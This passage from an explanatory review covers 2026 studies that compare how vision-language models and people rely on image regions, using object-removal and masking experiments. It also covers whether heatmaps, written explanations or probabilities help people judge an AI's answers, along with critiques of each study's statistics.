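| Highest quarter | 91.8 | 100.0 |

The team uses this to show that human disagreement doesn't explain the gap. However, sorting the scenes by human agreement almost guarantees that the two groups of people will match in the top quarters. The two groups' scores also seem to use the same ten descriptions of each original photograph, which would make them more alike. The models' 91.8 per cent is more informative because it shows that models usually choose the same object when people have a clear favourite.

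Compared with people, the models' descriptions changed more when the missing object was large, central or high in contrast, and less when it was a person. Only the size difference significantly predicted which models matched people less well (a correlation of −0.61 across the 19 models). The gap in matching remained when the team used an older editing model and when they used two other embedding models.

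A low score doesn't always mean that a model ignored an object. Removing a fishing rod from one photograph changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to rubbish, but the rod did not score highest for any of the 19 models. The team points out that models can often infer a missing object from its surroundings, or describe it as if it were still there.

People can also produce misleading scores. Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*. A birthday party with candles and party hats still looks like a birthday party after the cake is removed, so the cake can seem unimportant. In a scene of a fight beside a table of bottles, removing only the table leaves the bottles floating, and anyone who mentions this will make the table seem important. Testing people and models on the same edits makes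 the comparison fairer, but both sets of maps can still be wrong.

The same study found that object-removal maps change with the meaning of a scene. It used 18 pairs of photographs that look alike but show different events. DeepGaze, a model trained on eye movements, made almost the same map for both photographs in a pair, with a median correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.50 to 0.55 for the object-removal maps and 0.25 for people's eye movements.

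### Hiding a third of the image

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had people and models describe images partly covered by ordinary black masks. They used 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames showing complex social behaviour, and made three masked versions of each, with the mask in a different position. Each mask covered about a third of the image, roughly 80 times the share that the chemistry square hides. Sixty people described the 600 masked images, 20 for each mask position, and no one saw the same image twice. Nine models released between 2017 and 2025 also described them.

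For each image, the team measured how much each mask changed the descriptions, then correlated the three values for the model with the three for people. If this correlation was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people, they recorded a "spatial dependence error", meaning that the model and people had relied on different regions.

Spatial dependence errors became less common on the film frames over the years but stayed about level on the everyday photographs. They were the only one of five error types that remained notable in recent models, which had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing objects. They also did the least harm. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, descriptions without errors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the best human description, compared with 0.56 for descriptions with a spatial dependence error and 0.38 for those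 with an invented object. A model can apparently rely on different regions from people and still describe the scene fairly well.

Three positions are very few for a correlation, though. If the values for people and the model were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would still be above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 per cent of the time. Some spatial dependence errors and some apparent agreements are therefore probably noise.

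The black fill may also have affected the older models. One film frame shows people fleeing a fire, and the oldest model, from 2017, described it as a group of people in front of a building. With part of the frame blacked out, it described a man "standing in a dark room". Google's Gemini still mentioned the burning house under the same mask.

### Does a heatmap help people judge an answer?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI's answer. They used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing panel from eight options. Some participants saw occlusion heatmaps and others saw written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The heatmaps came from DCNet, a vision network trained on these puzzles, not from a vision-language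 model.

In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

| Stage | Correct answers (%) | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8 | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy, but the explanations only made them more confident and did not help them spot mistakes. In the 206 cases where a student had first disagreed with the AI, the students' accuracy when the AI was wrong was 33.7 per cent both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8 to 62.0 per cent. These results combine heatmaps and written explanations.

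In another experiment, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, each attempted ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI help got 24.6 per cent right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a heatmap, a written explanation or the probabilities of all eight options. They averaged between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences between them. A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60 per cent.

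With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Scores on ten puzzles vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of about 5 points. The groups also saw different puzzles, and the written explanations accompanied answers from a different model.

To make the heatmaps, Cohen and colleagues moved a black 20-pixel square across each panel in steps of 10 pixels. They recorded how much the answer's score changed but not in which direction, so students couldn't tell whether a bright region supported the answer or counted against it. They also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, apparently one panel at a time, which would give even an irrelevant panel a bright spot. Of the three kinds of explanation, heatmaps got the lowest average ratings for understanding, clarity and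 trust, although only the differences in clarity were significant.

Showing students the AI's probabilities was more promising. Those who saw them corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who saw written explanations, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The team also calculated that accuracy would have risen to 69.5 per cent if the AI's answer had counted only when its top two probabilities differed by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. Researchers running an occlusion study already have these probabilities, so they could show them beside the map.

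Visual explanations may work better when people can check the highlighted evidence. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about documents and draws a rectangle around the text that contains its answer. Participants reliably distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The model produces these rectangles itself, without occlusion, but the result suggests why the RAVEN heatmaps were less helpful. Anyone can compare the text in a rectangle with the question, whereas someone shown a bright patch on a puzzle still has to work out the rule. A red patch on the steep part of a titration curve would be easy for a chemist to check, but not for a student who doesn't know what an equivalence point is.
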